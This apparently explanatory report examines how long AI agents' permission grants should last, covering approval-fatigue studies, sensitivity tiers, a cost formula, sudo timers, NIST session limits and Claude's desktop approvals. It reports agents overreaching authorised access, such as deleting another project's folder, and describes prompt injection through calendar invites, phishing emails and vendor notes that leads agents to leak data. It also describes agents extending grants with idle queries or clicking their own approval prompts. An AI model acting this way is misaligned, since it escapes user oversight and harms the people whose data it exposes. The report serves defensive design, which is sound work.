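Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions, containing 1,435 tool calls, and identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had already authorised. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 6 of these, or 2.1%, while ConLeash caught 278. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. They also say that Anthropic's reviewer serves a different purpose, which is to judge whether an action is dangerous in itself. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted another project's folder, and the reviewer allowed it as an ordinary file operation.

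Automated review is therefore a poor substitute for an end condition. It may well stop an agent from deleting the web shop's orders, but it can't be relied on to detect that permission to change delivery dates has lapsed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the manager's database correction.

### Whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions

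If users' attention is limited, removing needless prompts should leave more of it for the prompts that remain. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests this idea with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

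One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How the group handled permissions | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved |
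|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review, then approval | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules removed about 40% of the prompts, yet more overreach got through. "Allow" rules accounted for only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of their decisions, and they approved two thirds of the overreach when prompted. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already been careful, but the study didn't test this. Some people also joined the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Using rules took 129 seconds on average, including the time to write them, against 142 seconds for approving everything, and that difference could be chance.

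The automated-review group is a cleaner test of whether fewer prompts help, because the reviewer removed only eight prompts, all about necessary actions, and participants still saw all seven overreaching actions. They approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt, so removing harmless prompts produced no visible improvement. But the whole study took about eleven minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, whereas the low catch rate among Anthropic's testers came after 50 prompts.

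Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what could happen over a longer run. The simulated reviewer's reliability after ℓ prompts is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the number of prompts the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. Asking about all of them let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking only about the 64% that looked riskiest let 42% through. Prompts about harmless actions had used up attention that the reviewer needed for the dangerous ones.

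Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the result follows from the assumption. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about one in six dangerous commands when fresh. The simulation shows how asking about everything could backfire, but the best number of prompts for a real person is still unknown.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) concludes that fewer prompts help only if the ones that remain are the ones that matter. It compared several policies for simulated approvers who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. Asking only about amounts of money and new payees lowered the rate slightly, to 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that the policy now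 allowed without a prompt. Asking less often had nearly solved the problem of tired approval, but the actions it no longer asked about let in almost as many attacks as it prevented. The ranking of the policies also changed with the assumed rate of fatigue.

An all-day calendar grant removes more than thirty prompts to the manager about an action that can do little harm. An all-day database grant removes only one prompt, at three o'clock, when the assistant reruns the correction from a spreadsheet that now contains her colleague's draft dates.

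## Setting the length by sensitivity

The manager's calendar grant can reasonably run all day, while her database grant should end within minutes. Most grants fall in between. Whoever sets their length has to weigh how disruptive another prompt would be, how long the work is likely to last, and how much harm the access could do, which is the hardest of the three to estimate.

### What makes a grant sensitive

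A grant's sensitivity is the harm it makes possible, intended or not. It depends on whether the agent can make changes or only read, whether those changes are reversible, whether the effects reach people outside the organisation, whose data it is, and what the agent could do by combining the grant with its others.

Many permission systems mainly distinguish reading from writing, which misses much of what a tool can do. Yan had three people label 120 agent tools by everything each tool could do, such as searching, deleting, sending or spending, and their labels agreed closely. A simpler method that used only the broad levels "read", "write" and "admin" reproduced the full set of labels for only 16.7% of the tools. Yan also labels the kind of data separately from the kind of action, because reading a bank record exposes someone's finances even though it changes nothing.

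People don't treat all reading as harmless either. In Yan's simulated day, 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners, and 98.1% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

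An action is less sensitive if it can be undone. Of the same practitioners, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, but one described keeping backups and a version history so that mistakes could be reversed. The manager's company could also restore the old delivery dates from a backup, but some customers would already have seen the wrong ones.

These considerations sort grants into rough tiers. When they point to different tiers, the grant belongs in the highest one, much as Yan's software applies the most restrictive rule when several match.

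| Tier | What the access makes possible | The manager's grants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading information that could harm nobody, or making changes that are private and easy to undo | Seeing when she is free or busy |
| Medium | Reading private information, or acting outside the company where one mistake does limited harm | Reading full calendar entries; sending email |
| High | Changing records that many people rely on, spending large sums, or reading passwords and keys | Writing to the production database |

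Software can help with the sorting but can't yet do it alone. Yan's model-based classifier matched people's judgment of the main action for 90 of 100 tools it had not seen before. But a rule blocking a whole category of action would have missed 14% of the tools in that category. When Yan ran the classifier repeatedly on ten deliberately difficult tools, its action labels changed for five of them.

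### A calendar with secrets in it

Calendar access is harder to place in the low tier than it looks. If the manager has a two o'clock entry called "Warehouse redundancies: first list", an assistant that can read it has information that could hurt her colleagues and that she isn't free to share. Other people can also use calendar invitations to attack the assistant. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes how a malicious invitation could make Google's assistant write summaries of a user's private meetings into a new calendar event. Google has since fixed the flaw, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026).

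The tier can change while a grant is running. Surapani and colleagues list a change in an object's sensitivity as one way that valid authority becomes stale. If the manager approves calendar access at nine and someone adds the redundancy meeting at noon, the grant covers confidential information that wasn't in the calendar when she approved it.

A shorter grant would help a little, but a narrower one would help far more. The assistant is looking for free times, so it only needs to know when she is busy, not why. Access to free and busy times stays in the low tier no matter what anyone writes in the calendar.

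### Harmless grants that leak data together

Two grants that are harmless separately can leak data together. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes an agent with two skills, or add-ons, one for reading an Outlook inbox and one for sending email to any address. A user asked the agent to go through the inbox and handle what was needed. The agent read a phishing email alongside a message from the company's finance chief, then sent data to the attacker. When the agent had no sending skill, the attack failed with the same request and phishing email.

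Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for such combinations in ClawHub, a public registry of skills. They defined ten risky combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills, 651 contained none of the ten. Software flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills because the two skills together completed a risky combination.

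Most of the flags were false alarms. After a person checked a sample of 200, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of flagged combinations were real risks, or perhaps 4% of all pairs. That is still several thousand pairs that checking one skill at a time would miss.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for designers. It advises that an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. A session here means work within one context window, the text the model can process at once.

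The manager's assistant breaks the rule if it reads emails from strangers, reads her full calendar and sends emails without asking. Possible fixes, based on Meta's example of an email assistant, include letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

An assistant can carry information from one grant into the next, even if the first ends before the second begins. If the calendar grant ends at ten and the email grant starts at eleven, the assistant may still have the redundancy entry in its context and can send it out. To prevent this, the harness would have to start a fresh context or take away the ability to send, as Silverlock's Trust Ratchet does. Meta warns that its rule doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent that satisfies the rule can still need a short grant.

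Some leaks go to a permitted recipient. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name in the request all look fine.

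The researchers gave 80 volunteers a mix of harmless requests and requests that broke the user's instructions. People approved 55.0% of the requests that broke the instructions when they saw a conventional prompt, and 24.2% when the prompt repeated the instructions and traced the file back to its sources. An agent with a lasting grant to email the auditor would have sent the file without any prompt, so the sensitivity of that grant depends on what else the agent has been reading.

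### What people choose for themselves

A harness could leave the question to users. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied what 203 people in the United States would let an agent share. They built a website where participants trained an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions from a pool covering eight areas of life, such as health, travel and finance. In five of the 20, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

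For each piece of data, participants chose "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never share". The first option is in effect a grant with no end, and the second is a single-use grant. Participants had no option in between, so we can't tell from the study how many would have picked "for today".

The answers varied a lot with context. People chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of requests about finance, and their answers also differed between tools.

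| Tool and area | Always share | Share, ask next time | Don't share, ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, for health | 54.8% | 35.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Calendar, for work | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Cloud drive, for social life | 27.9% | 54.1% | 13.1% | 4.9% |
| Email, for work | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Cloud drive, for travel | 17.8% | 56.3% | 9.6% | 16.4% |

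The cloud drive did worst for travel because its files were passport scans and visa records. Wu and colleagues conclude that a category such as "travel" is too broad to predict what people will allow.

On average, people rank access roughly as a tiered system would, but any fixed tier would suit many of them badly. Nearly half the answers about work calendars were "share, ask next time", and almost as many were "always share". For account credentials, participants split almost evenly between sharing and refusing.

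People's choices aren't a good measure of danger, though. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data that participants wrongly believed it needed, they shared it 78.2% of the time. They were also answering questions about an imaginary assistant and might behave differently with their own passports. A tier therefore works better as a maximum length than as a fixed one. The manager could always shorten a grant, but she would need a good reason to extend a high-tier one past its limit.

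Personalised limits would be better still if software could work out what each person considers sensitive. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether someone would share or refuse, and it was right 85.1% of the time when it had that person's earlier decisions. Without them, it was right 66.9% of the time, which is less than the 69.3% that guessing "share" every time would have achieved on their data. Even with the earlier decisions, the model would have allowed 15.2% of the requests that people refused.

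Flemings and Annavaram (2026) set a harder test in *PrivacySim*, using 1,000 people from five studies, including Wu's. They gave nine language models various combinations of each person's demographics, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, and asked them to predict that person's answers on the original scales. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers, so a harness can't reliably tell what someone considers sensitive from this kind of information.

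### A formula for the length

Once someone has roughly estimated a grant's sensitivity, a short calculation gives a length. Let *c* be the burden of each prompt, *h* the expected harm from each hour of unneeded access, and *D* the average number of hours the work needs the access. If the work is equally likely to stop in any minute, however long it has already lasted, its duration follows an exponential distribution. The chance that the work is still going after *T* hours is *e*^(−*T*/*D*).

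Suppose the user approves a grant of *T* hours, and the agent asks again at expiry only if the work still needs the access. Work that has already lasted an hour has the same expected time left as it had at the start, so the best *T* is the same at every renewal. The average number of grants is 1/(1 − *e*^(−*T*/*D*)). Each grant costs one prompt and lasts *T* hours, and the work uses *D* hours of the total. The rest is unneeded time, so

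expected cost = (*c* + *hT*)/(1 − *e*^(−*T*/*D*)) − *hD*

A longer *T* means fewer prompts but more unneeded time. The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero. With *x* = *T*/*D*, that happens when

*e*^*x* − 1 − *x* = *c*/(*hD*)

For grants that are short compared with the work, the left side is about *x*²/2, which gives

*T* ≈ √(2*cD*/*h*)

The square root means that access four times as dangerous should have a grant about half as long.

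The inputs below are invented, so the results only illustrate how the formula behaves. A prompt costs 50 cents, which is 36 seconds of work at $50 an hour. Hossain and colleagues measured median decision times in that range, from 16 to 39 seconds depending on the interface. The work lasts four hours on average in every row, so only the sensitivity changes.

| Grant | Cost of an unneeded hour (*h*) | Best length (*T*) | Average number of prompts | Expected cost |
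|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | $0.01 | About 11 hours | 1.1 | $0.61 |
| Email | $1 | About 1.85 hours | 2.7 | $2.35 |
| Database | $100 | About 12 minutes | 21 | $20.33 |

Each unneeded hour of the database grant is ten thousand times as harmful as an hour of the calendar grant, but the best length for the database grant is only about 1/56 as long. The square-root shortcut gives 12 minutes for the database and two hours for email, both close to the exact answers. It gives 20 hours for the calendar, which is much too long because the calendar grant outlasts the work.

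Grant lengths don't need to be exact. Doubling or halving the database grant from its best length raises the expected cost by about a quarter, and an eight-hour calendar grant costs only two cents more than an eleven-hour one. A few tiers with round numbers would therefore add little to the expected cost, as long as each grant is in the right tier.

### The precedent of file leases

Computer scientists faced a similar choice in the 1980s. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) studied computers that kept copies of files from a shared server. Each copy came with a lease, a promise that nobody would change the file during a fixed term unless the computer holding the lease agreed. Short leases required frequent renewal requests, while long leases allowed a computer that had crashed or stopped using the file to hold up changes. For AI assistants, renewals correspond to permission prompts, and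 leases on unused files correspond to access that lasts longer than the assistant needs it.

Gray and Cheriton assumed that reads arrive at random at an average rate *R*. A lease of *t* seconds serves the read that starts it and about *Rt* more, so renewal traffic falls in proportion to

1/(1 + *Rt*)

The measured rate on a real system was 0.864 reads per second. At that rate, a ten-second lease cuts renewal traffic to about a tenth of what it would be if the server checked every read. The server's total traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

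Gray and Cheriton's formula gives no best lease length, because traffic keeps falling as leases get longer. They chose about ten seconds because longer leases saved little more traffic but had all the drawbacks of long leases. The same approach works for access grants when nobody can estimate *h*. If the work lasts four hours on average, one-hour grants need 4.5 prompts, four-hour grants need 1.6 and eight-hour grants need 1.2. Going from one hour to four saves about three prompts, but going from four to eight saves less than half a prompt.

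They also found that real programs read files in bursts, which made short leases work even better than the model predicted. The manager's emails also come in bursts, mostly before lunch, so a short email grant may cover several with little idle time afterwards.

Gray and Cheriton suggested that the server give no lease on a file that many people were changing, and automatically renew leases on standard system programs, which almost everyone read and hardly anyone changed. A harness could likewise renew the manager's free-and-busy access without asking but grant no lasting access to the database. Official login rules set shorter time limits for higher levels of assurance on the same principle.

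The comparison has limits. Gray and Cheriton could measure how often programs read files, but nobody can measure *h* directly. A file server also checks every renewal the same way, while a person may check less carefully after approving many of them.

### Problems with the assumptions

The cost of an unneeded hour is the chance of misuse in that hour multiplied by the harm from one misuse. An *h* of $100 could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 loss, or a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $1 million loss. The manager can reasonably guess the cost of repairing the order records, but she has little idea how often someone will try to misuse her assistant.

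The chance of misuse also depends on the model. Wang, Qian and colleagues gave Claude models pairs of skills that together could download and run a malicious program, then directly asked the models to do so. Haiku 4.5 attempted at least the download in all 39 trials, while Sonnet 4.6 refused. Changing the model can therefore greatly change *h* for the same grant.

Because of the square root, an error in *h* changes the best length less than proportionally. If the true figure for the database is $400, the best length is 6 minutes, and if it is $25, the best length is 24 minutes. An error in the tier is more serious. Treating the database like email would give it a grant of 1.85 hours and raise the expected cost from $20 to about $101.

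The formula also assumes that every prompt costs the same and that the user answers each one carefully. The database row has 21 prompts, and people become less careful as prompts accumulate. A manipulated agent could also ask for a renewal after the work is done, and a tired user might approve it. If this loss of attention raises the cost of a prompt from $0.50 to $2, the best length doubles to about 24 minutes and the number of prompts falls to about 11.

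Even this correction treats the prompts as separate from the rest of the day. In practice, the database prompts would also make the manager less careful about email.

Many jobs have a known end, which the exponential distribution doesn't account for. The manager's correction takes four minutes. If the formula uses only the average length of such work, also four minutes, it gives a grant of about 87 seconds. She would then see about three prompts on average, at an expected cost of $2.93. If she knows that the job will take four minutes, she can approve it once for exactly that long. That costs 50 cents and leaves no unneeded time, although she might sensibly allow an extra minute in case the database is slow.

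Narrowing the scope often saves more than any choice of length. Suppose the harness limits the database grant to the delivery dates of late orders, which lowers *h* from $100 to $1. For work lasting four hours on average, the best length rises from 12 minutes to 1.85 hours, the number of prompts falls from 21 to fewer than three, and the expected cost drops from $20.33 to $2.35. A narrow grant still has to end, because even the strictest matching that Zhang and colleagues tested left some exposure.

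### When single-use approval is cheaper

A single-use grant has no unneeded time, so its cost depends only on the number of prompts. If the agent needs the access *n* times, separate approvals cost *nc*. At the best length, the cost of timed grants simplifies to *c* + *hT*. Single-use approval is therefore cheaper when

*n* < 1 + *hT*/*c*

With the same invented prices, single-use approval costs less than timed grants for one use of the calendar, up to four emails, or up to 40 database writes. If the assistant reads the calendar 16 times in four hours, separate approvals cost $8 and timed grants cost 61 cents.

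Very short grants can be worse than either. If the assistant reads the calendar every 15 minutes and each grant lasts 10 minutes, the manager gets a prompt for every read, and the access stays open for nearly 10 minutes afterwards. Gray and Cheriton similarly found that a lease too short for the computer to use slowed down changes to the file without saving any checks.

A limit on the number of uses can fill some of the gap. Surapani and colleagues list such limits among the defences against stale authority. For example, the manager could approve three database writes within ten minutes, and the grant would end after the third write or when the time ran out.

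The formula compares only prompts and time, but separate approvals also let the user see each action before it happens. If the assistant sends five emails for the manager over a morning, separate approvals cost $2.50 and timed grants cost $2.35. For the extra 15 cents, she can check every recipient before an email goes out, which is worth it if she reads the prompts.

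## Session windows and idle timers

If a manager gives an AI assistant access to email at nine with a two-hour absolute limit, the access ends at eleven. With a two-hour idle limit, it may last all day, because the timer restarts whenever the assistant sends an email.

Let *t*₀ be the time of approval, *A* the absolute limit, *I* the idle limit, and *L* the time of the last activity that the grant allowed. The approval counts as the first activity. With both limits in force, the grant is valid at time *t* if

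*t* < min(*t*₀ + *A*, *L* + *I*)

The absolute expiry, *t*₀ + *A*, is fixed, while the idle expiry, *L* + *I*, moves forward with every use, so engineers also call this arrangement a sliding window. If the manager goes home and leaves the assistant reading her calendar every 15 minutes under a 30-minute idle limit, each read resets the idle timer before it runs out, and the grant lasts until the absolute expiry.

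| Time | Event | Expiry with the idle limit alone | Expiry with an eight-hour absolute limit as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The manager approves access | 9:30 | 9:30 |
| 9:15 | The assistant reads the calendar | 9:45 | 9:45 |
| 16:45 | The assistant reads it again | 17:15 | 17:00 |
| 17:00 | The assistant tries to read it | 17:30 | Already over |
| 17:30 | The manager goes home | 18:00 | Already over |
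| 3:00 | The assistant tries to read it | 3:30 | Already over |

With the idle limit alone, the grant never ends, because the assistant never leaves a gap of 30 minutes.

Less regular work does leave gaps eventually, but the wait can be long. If uses arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the expected life of the grant is

(*e*^(*λI*) − 1)/*λ*

With four uses an hour and a 30-minute idle limit, the grant lasts 1.6 hours on average. With twelve uses an hour, it lasts 33.5 hours. Tripling the activity makes the grant last about 21 times as long, so an idle limit that suits a person may hardly limit a busy agent. Real work comes in bursts, with longer gaps than this formula assumes, but a program that checks something on a schedule has no such gaps.

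### How sudo's timer works

The `sudo` command has a sliding window that many programmers use daily. It normally asks for a password before it grants higher privileges, but it remembers a correct one for a while to avoid asking before every command. Arch Linux's *sudoers* (2025), the manual for its permission rules, and Arch Linux's *SUDOERS_TIMESTAMP(5)*, which covers the format of its records, describe the process:

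1. The user runs a command through `sudo`. If there is no valid record for this terminal, `sudo` asks for the password.
2. After a correct password, `sudo` writes a record with the ID of the user who authenticated, the terminal, its session ID, the time that session started, and a time stamp.
3. At the next command, `sudo` looks for a record that matches the terminal and session. If the time stamp is recent enough, it doesn't ask for the password.
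4. It then replaces the time stamp with the current time.

The last step makes the window slide. With a five-minute limit, an administrator who types her password at 10:00 and uses `sudo` every four minutes can continue until evening without retyping it. The record couldn't be used to enforce an absolute limit counted from when she typed her password, because each command overwrites that time.

The Sudo project (2022) explains that some people ran scripts to check whether `sudo` still remembered their password, and every check restarted the five-minute timer. Version 1.9.12 added an option, `-N`, that leaves the timer unchanged. An agent that regularly tests whether its access still works could accidentally keep extending its grant in the same way.

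The standard `sudo` limit is five minutes. Debian raises it to 15, according to *SUDOERS_TIMESTAMP(5)*, and Datadog's *Require Re-Authentication When Using the sudo Command* gives the same figure for Ubuntu. A security checklist in Tenable's *5.2.6 Ensure sudo timestamp_timeout is configured* sets a maximum of 15 minutes. With a limit of zero, `sudo` asks for a password every time, and many organisations choose this because they consider even five minutes a risk. A negative number removes the time limit until the machine restarts. Ubuntu's newer default version, sudo-rs, rejects negative numbers, as a user reported in the forum thread *Sudo-rs is now default for Questing Quokka*.

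Originally, `sudo` kept one empty file per user and used the file's modification time as the time stamp. A password typed in one window could therefore cover commands in another. Per-terminal records prevent this, and the US defence baseline for Apple computers requires them. STIG Viewer's *The macOS system must configure sudoers timestamp type* (2026) explains that someone who finds an unlocked computer or an abandoned login might otherwise run privileged commands without a password. The protection is only partial, since an intruder who arrives within five minutes can type in the window already open.

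The developers later added the session ID and its start time, because a record could otherwise outlast a login and work again in a later one. Johnsson (2026) reports in *sudoers-rs nolonger seems to support timestamp_type* that administrators can't switch to one record for all terminals in sudo-rs. If a coding agent runs commands in the user's terminal session, a password she typed for something else can also authorize the agent's commands. If the agent runs them without a terminal, `sudo` ties the record to the parent process instead, and the agent will probably need a separate password entry.

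On some desktops, an ordinary user can change the system time, and setting it back would extend the window. Where the system allows, `sudo` therefore uses a clock that never moves backwards and keeps counting while the computer sleeps. If someone closes a laptop for an hour, the five-minute window will have expired by the time it wakes.

`sudo` checks the timer only when a command starts. If the administrator opens a privileged shell at 10:00, the shell still has its privileges at noon. A separate setting can stop commands that run too long. When the timer expires after five minutes, she must prove her identity again to use `sudo`, but her permission to use it lasts until somebody edits the rules.

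### Official limits for logins

US federal guidelines for online services require the absolute limit that `sudo` lacks. The standards agency NIST published the current edition of *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63B-4, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, in July 2025. Its limits depend on how certain a service needs to be about who has logged in. The figures below come from the guidelines' chapter *Authentication Assurance Levels*.

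| Level | Confidence in the login | Overall limit | Inactivity limit | After an inactivity timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | Basic | 30 days, recommended | Optional | The service decides |
| AAL2 | High | 24 hours, recommended | 1 hour, recommended | A password or biometric check may be enough |
| AAL3 | Very high | 12 hours, required | 15 minutes, recommended | A full login |

Only the 12-hour limit at AAL3 is binding. At the two lower levels, a service must set an overall limit but may depart from the recommended length. At AAL2, the previous edition required a new login after 12 hours or after 30 minutes of inactivity, according to OpenID Foundation Japan's *4. Authenticator Assurance Levels*. NIST has since doubled both figures and made them recommendations.

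Another chapter, NIST's *Session Management*, explains the purpose of the limits. A session here is an authenticated connection between a person's software and a service. Asking the person to log in again confirms that they haven't walked away without logging out. But services shouldn't ask too often, because irritated people look for workarounds, such as storing the secret they are supposed to enter. NIST also wants services to consider the surroundings, the type of device and whether the organisation manages it.

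NIST's overall limit caps how long a session can continue without the person proving who they are. A new login resets both timers, so someone who logs in every morning can keep an AAL2 session going for years. An agent's grant could work the same way if every renewal needed a fresh approval.

NIST's time limits suit AI assistants less well than its structure does. NIST chose the limits for people using an account, where the main danger is someone else taking over the device. Twelve hours would be far too long for the manager's four-minute database correction, even though the database belongs in the highest tier.

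### Whose activity counts

NIST defines an inactivity timeout by the absence of activity "from the subscriber", meaning the person who logged in. Services could long treat any request as a rough sign of that person, because somebody usually had to click or type to cause it. An AI agent can send requests all night without anyone clicking or typing, and each one looks like use of the account.

Warnings before expiry have the same problem. NIST lets a service alert the user that a session is about to end and offer to keep it active. An agent that controls the browser could accept the offer itself, perhaps without bad intent, since staying logged in helps it finish the job.

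NIST forbids services from treating an OAuth access token alone as evidence that the user is present, because an application may hold a token that works long after the user has left. If the manager's assistant sends an email at lunchtime, the mail provider can check that the token is valid but can't tell from it whether she is at her desk. The harness or the operating system has to supply that information.

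A harness therefore needs three separate clocks:

| Clock | What resets it | What a high reading suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the user was last present | An action that only the user can take, such as unlocking the screen with a fingerprint | Nobody may be there to notice a mistake |
| Time since the agent last used the grant | Any action under the grant | The work may be over |
| Age of the approval | A new approval | The facts may have changed |

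Suppose the manager approves email access at 13:00 and leaves her desk at 13:20, and the assistant sends an email at 14:05. At 14:10, she has been away for 50 minutes, the assistant has been idle for 5, and the approval is 70 minutes old. An ordinary idle timer that counts any activity would show 5 minutes, which is the least useful of the three for deciding whether the assistant should send another email unsupervised.

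The harness can set a limit on each clock and end the grant when any limit is reached. For email, the manager might choose 30 minutes of her absence, an hour without use, and two hours since approval. The grant would have ended at 13:50, before the message went out. For the calendar, she could leave out the limit on her absence, because finding free times while she is at lunch is part of the assistant's job and can do little harm.

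The clock on the agent's own activity helps end grants after the work has finished. If the database grant has a five-minute idle limit, it ends at 11:09 without anyone deciding that the correction was complete. But the agent controls this clock. If hidden instructions have misled the agent, it can keep the grant open by making a harmless query every four minutes, so its activity should never be able to extend a grant past the absolute limit.

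A user's presence is hard to measure. Keyboard and mouse input is a poor sign of it when the agent can also type and click, unless the system can tell the agent's input from the user's. An unlocked screen shows only that somebody unlocked it earlier. Answering a prompt on a phone shows that the user is reachable, which is useful, but if she is away from her desk, she can't see what is happening on her desktop or stop it from the keyboard. A harness should therefore not treat a phone reply as equivalent to presence at the desk.

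### Claude's control of desktop apps

Anthropic uses different time limits for the same kind of access in its desktop app. The app's computer use feature lets Claude take screenshots, click and type in other programs. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the first time Claude needs a program, a prompt offers the user "Allow for this session" or "Deny". A session is a single conversation.

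Claude's level of access depends on the type of program. It can view browsers and trading platforms but can't click or type in them. It can click but not type in terminals and code editors, and it has full control of most other programs. The user can't change these levels.

When a user starts a session in the ordinary way, an approval lasts for the whole session. When the session comes from Dispatch, the approval expires after 30 minutes and Claude has to ask again. Dispatch is a continuing conversation that people can use from their phones to give Claude work on their computers. It can open a coding session when the user asks for one, or on its own when it identifies the task as software development. The user gets a phone notification when Claude finishes or needs approval.

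The 30-minute limit appears to be absolute, since Anthropic mentions no activity that would reset it. A 30-minute idle limit would rarely end access before the work was finished, because Claude may click in a program every few seconds.

Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the obvious reason is that a Dispatch user is often away from the computer. Anthropic's announcement, *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), gives the example of Claude preparing a morning briefing while the user is on the train. The desktop computer has to stay awake with the app running.

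How a session started is only a rough guide to where the user is. A developer can start an ordinary session at her desk, approve a program and go to lunch, and the approval stays valid while nobody is watching. She can also write to Dispatch from the desktop and get the 30-minute limit even though she is at the screen. A harness that measured presence directly could shorten the grant in the first case and extend it in the second, but it would have to work out how to tell whether the user is there. Anthropic's rule depends only on the session's label, which a program can't easily get wrong.

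An agent with computer use could also approve its own requests by clicking on the prompt. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* explains that the command-line version leaves the terminal window out of Claude's screenshots, so Claude doesn't see the prompts in its own session. Any presence check needs a similar barrier, or the agent can reset the idle timer that is supposed to show whether its user is there.

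### Shorter grants for absent users

The first argument for a shorter limit is that users can intervene only while they are near the keyboard. In the command-line version, the user sees a notification that Claude is controlling the computer and can press Esc anywhere to stop it at once. When the user is away, a mistake that she would have stopped after ten seconds may continue until the task ends.

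When the user is away, an outdated approval is also more likely to go unnoticed. If a colleague messages a developer that the test database now contains real customer records, she might see the message at her desk and tell Claude to stop, but on the train she may not see it for an hour. Anyone who walks past can also use an unlocked computer in an empty office, a risk that both NIST's timeouts and `sudo`'s terminal records are meant to reduce. Locking the screen would address that risk more directly than a time limit, if the agent can keep working while the screen is locked.

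The objection is that people delegate tasks so they don't have to supervise them, and an absent user is the least able to renew a grant. Suppose Claude needs to use a program for two hours to finish a job for a developer. In an ordinary session, she approves it once. With a 30-minute limit, Claude needs her approval at the start and again after 30, 60 and 90 minutes of work. If she takes ten minutes to answer each renewal request, the job takes two and a half hours. If she is on a flight without a connection, the job stops after half an hour, and three quarters of the work is still undone when she lands.

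She may also judge the renewals badly, because a phone shows less of what Claude has been doing and she may be reading it while changing trains. After several routine requests, approval fatigue could lead her to approve by reflex, so the 30-minute check would interrupt her but give little protection.

The formula for grant length helps show where the disagreement lies. When the user is away, an unneeded hour of access is more harmful, which favours a shorter grant, but each prompt is also more disruptive, because the agent has to wait for an answer. If the harm and the disruption rise by the same factor, the best length doesn't change.

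In an invented example, work lasts two hours on average and each prompt costs 50 cents. A 30-minute limit is then best if an unneeded hour of access costs about $7. If waiting for a distant user raises the cost of a prompt to $5, the same limit is best only if an unneeded hour costs about $73. An unneeded hour of full control over a design program probably costs less than that, but an hour of control over a program that can change customers' records might cost that much. A single limit for every approved program is therefore likely to be too short for some and too long for others.

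Better renewal can reduce the conflict without making every grant longer. The harness could adapt NIST's warning before a timeout by asking for renewal ten minutes early, while Claude still has work to do, so that a slow answer causes no delay. It could also adopt NIST's lighter check at AAL2, letting a user who returns from a short absence confirm with a fingerprint that she is back and review the whole approval only when the absolute limit expires. For high-tier access, the AAL3 rule is a better model because it requires the full check even after a short absence.

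If the harness gets no answer, it should let the agent finish or undo any step that would be dangerous to leave half done, and then end the agent's use of the program. It can still let the agent do work that needs no further approval, such as reading code or preparing a draft for the user to check later.

The user can also set the time limit before she leaves. A developer who will be on a plane from two until four could approve Claude's use of a phone simulator until four, with no renewals in between. Nobody could stop Claude during the flight, so she should do this only with a program where she could easily undo anything that went wrong.

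## Restart resets and saved approvals

A grant can end without a timer when the harness storing it stops running. If the harness records "may edit the orders spreadsheet" only in memory, the grant disappears when the harness exits, because the operating system clears that memory. This loss of all unsaved grants is a restart reset. If the harness also writes the grant to a settings file, it reads the file the next time it starts and restores the grant.

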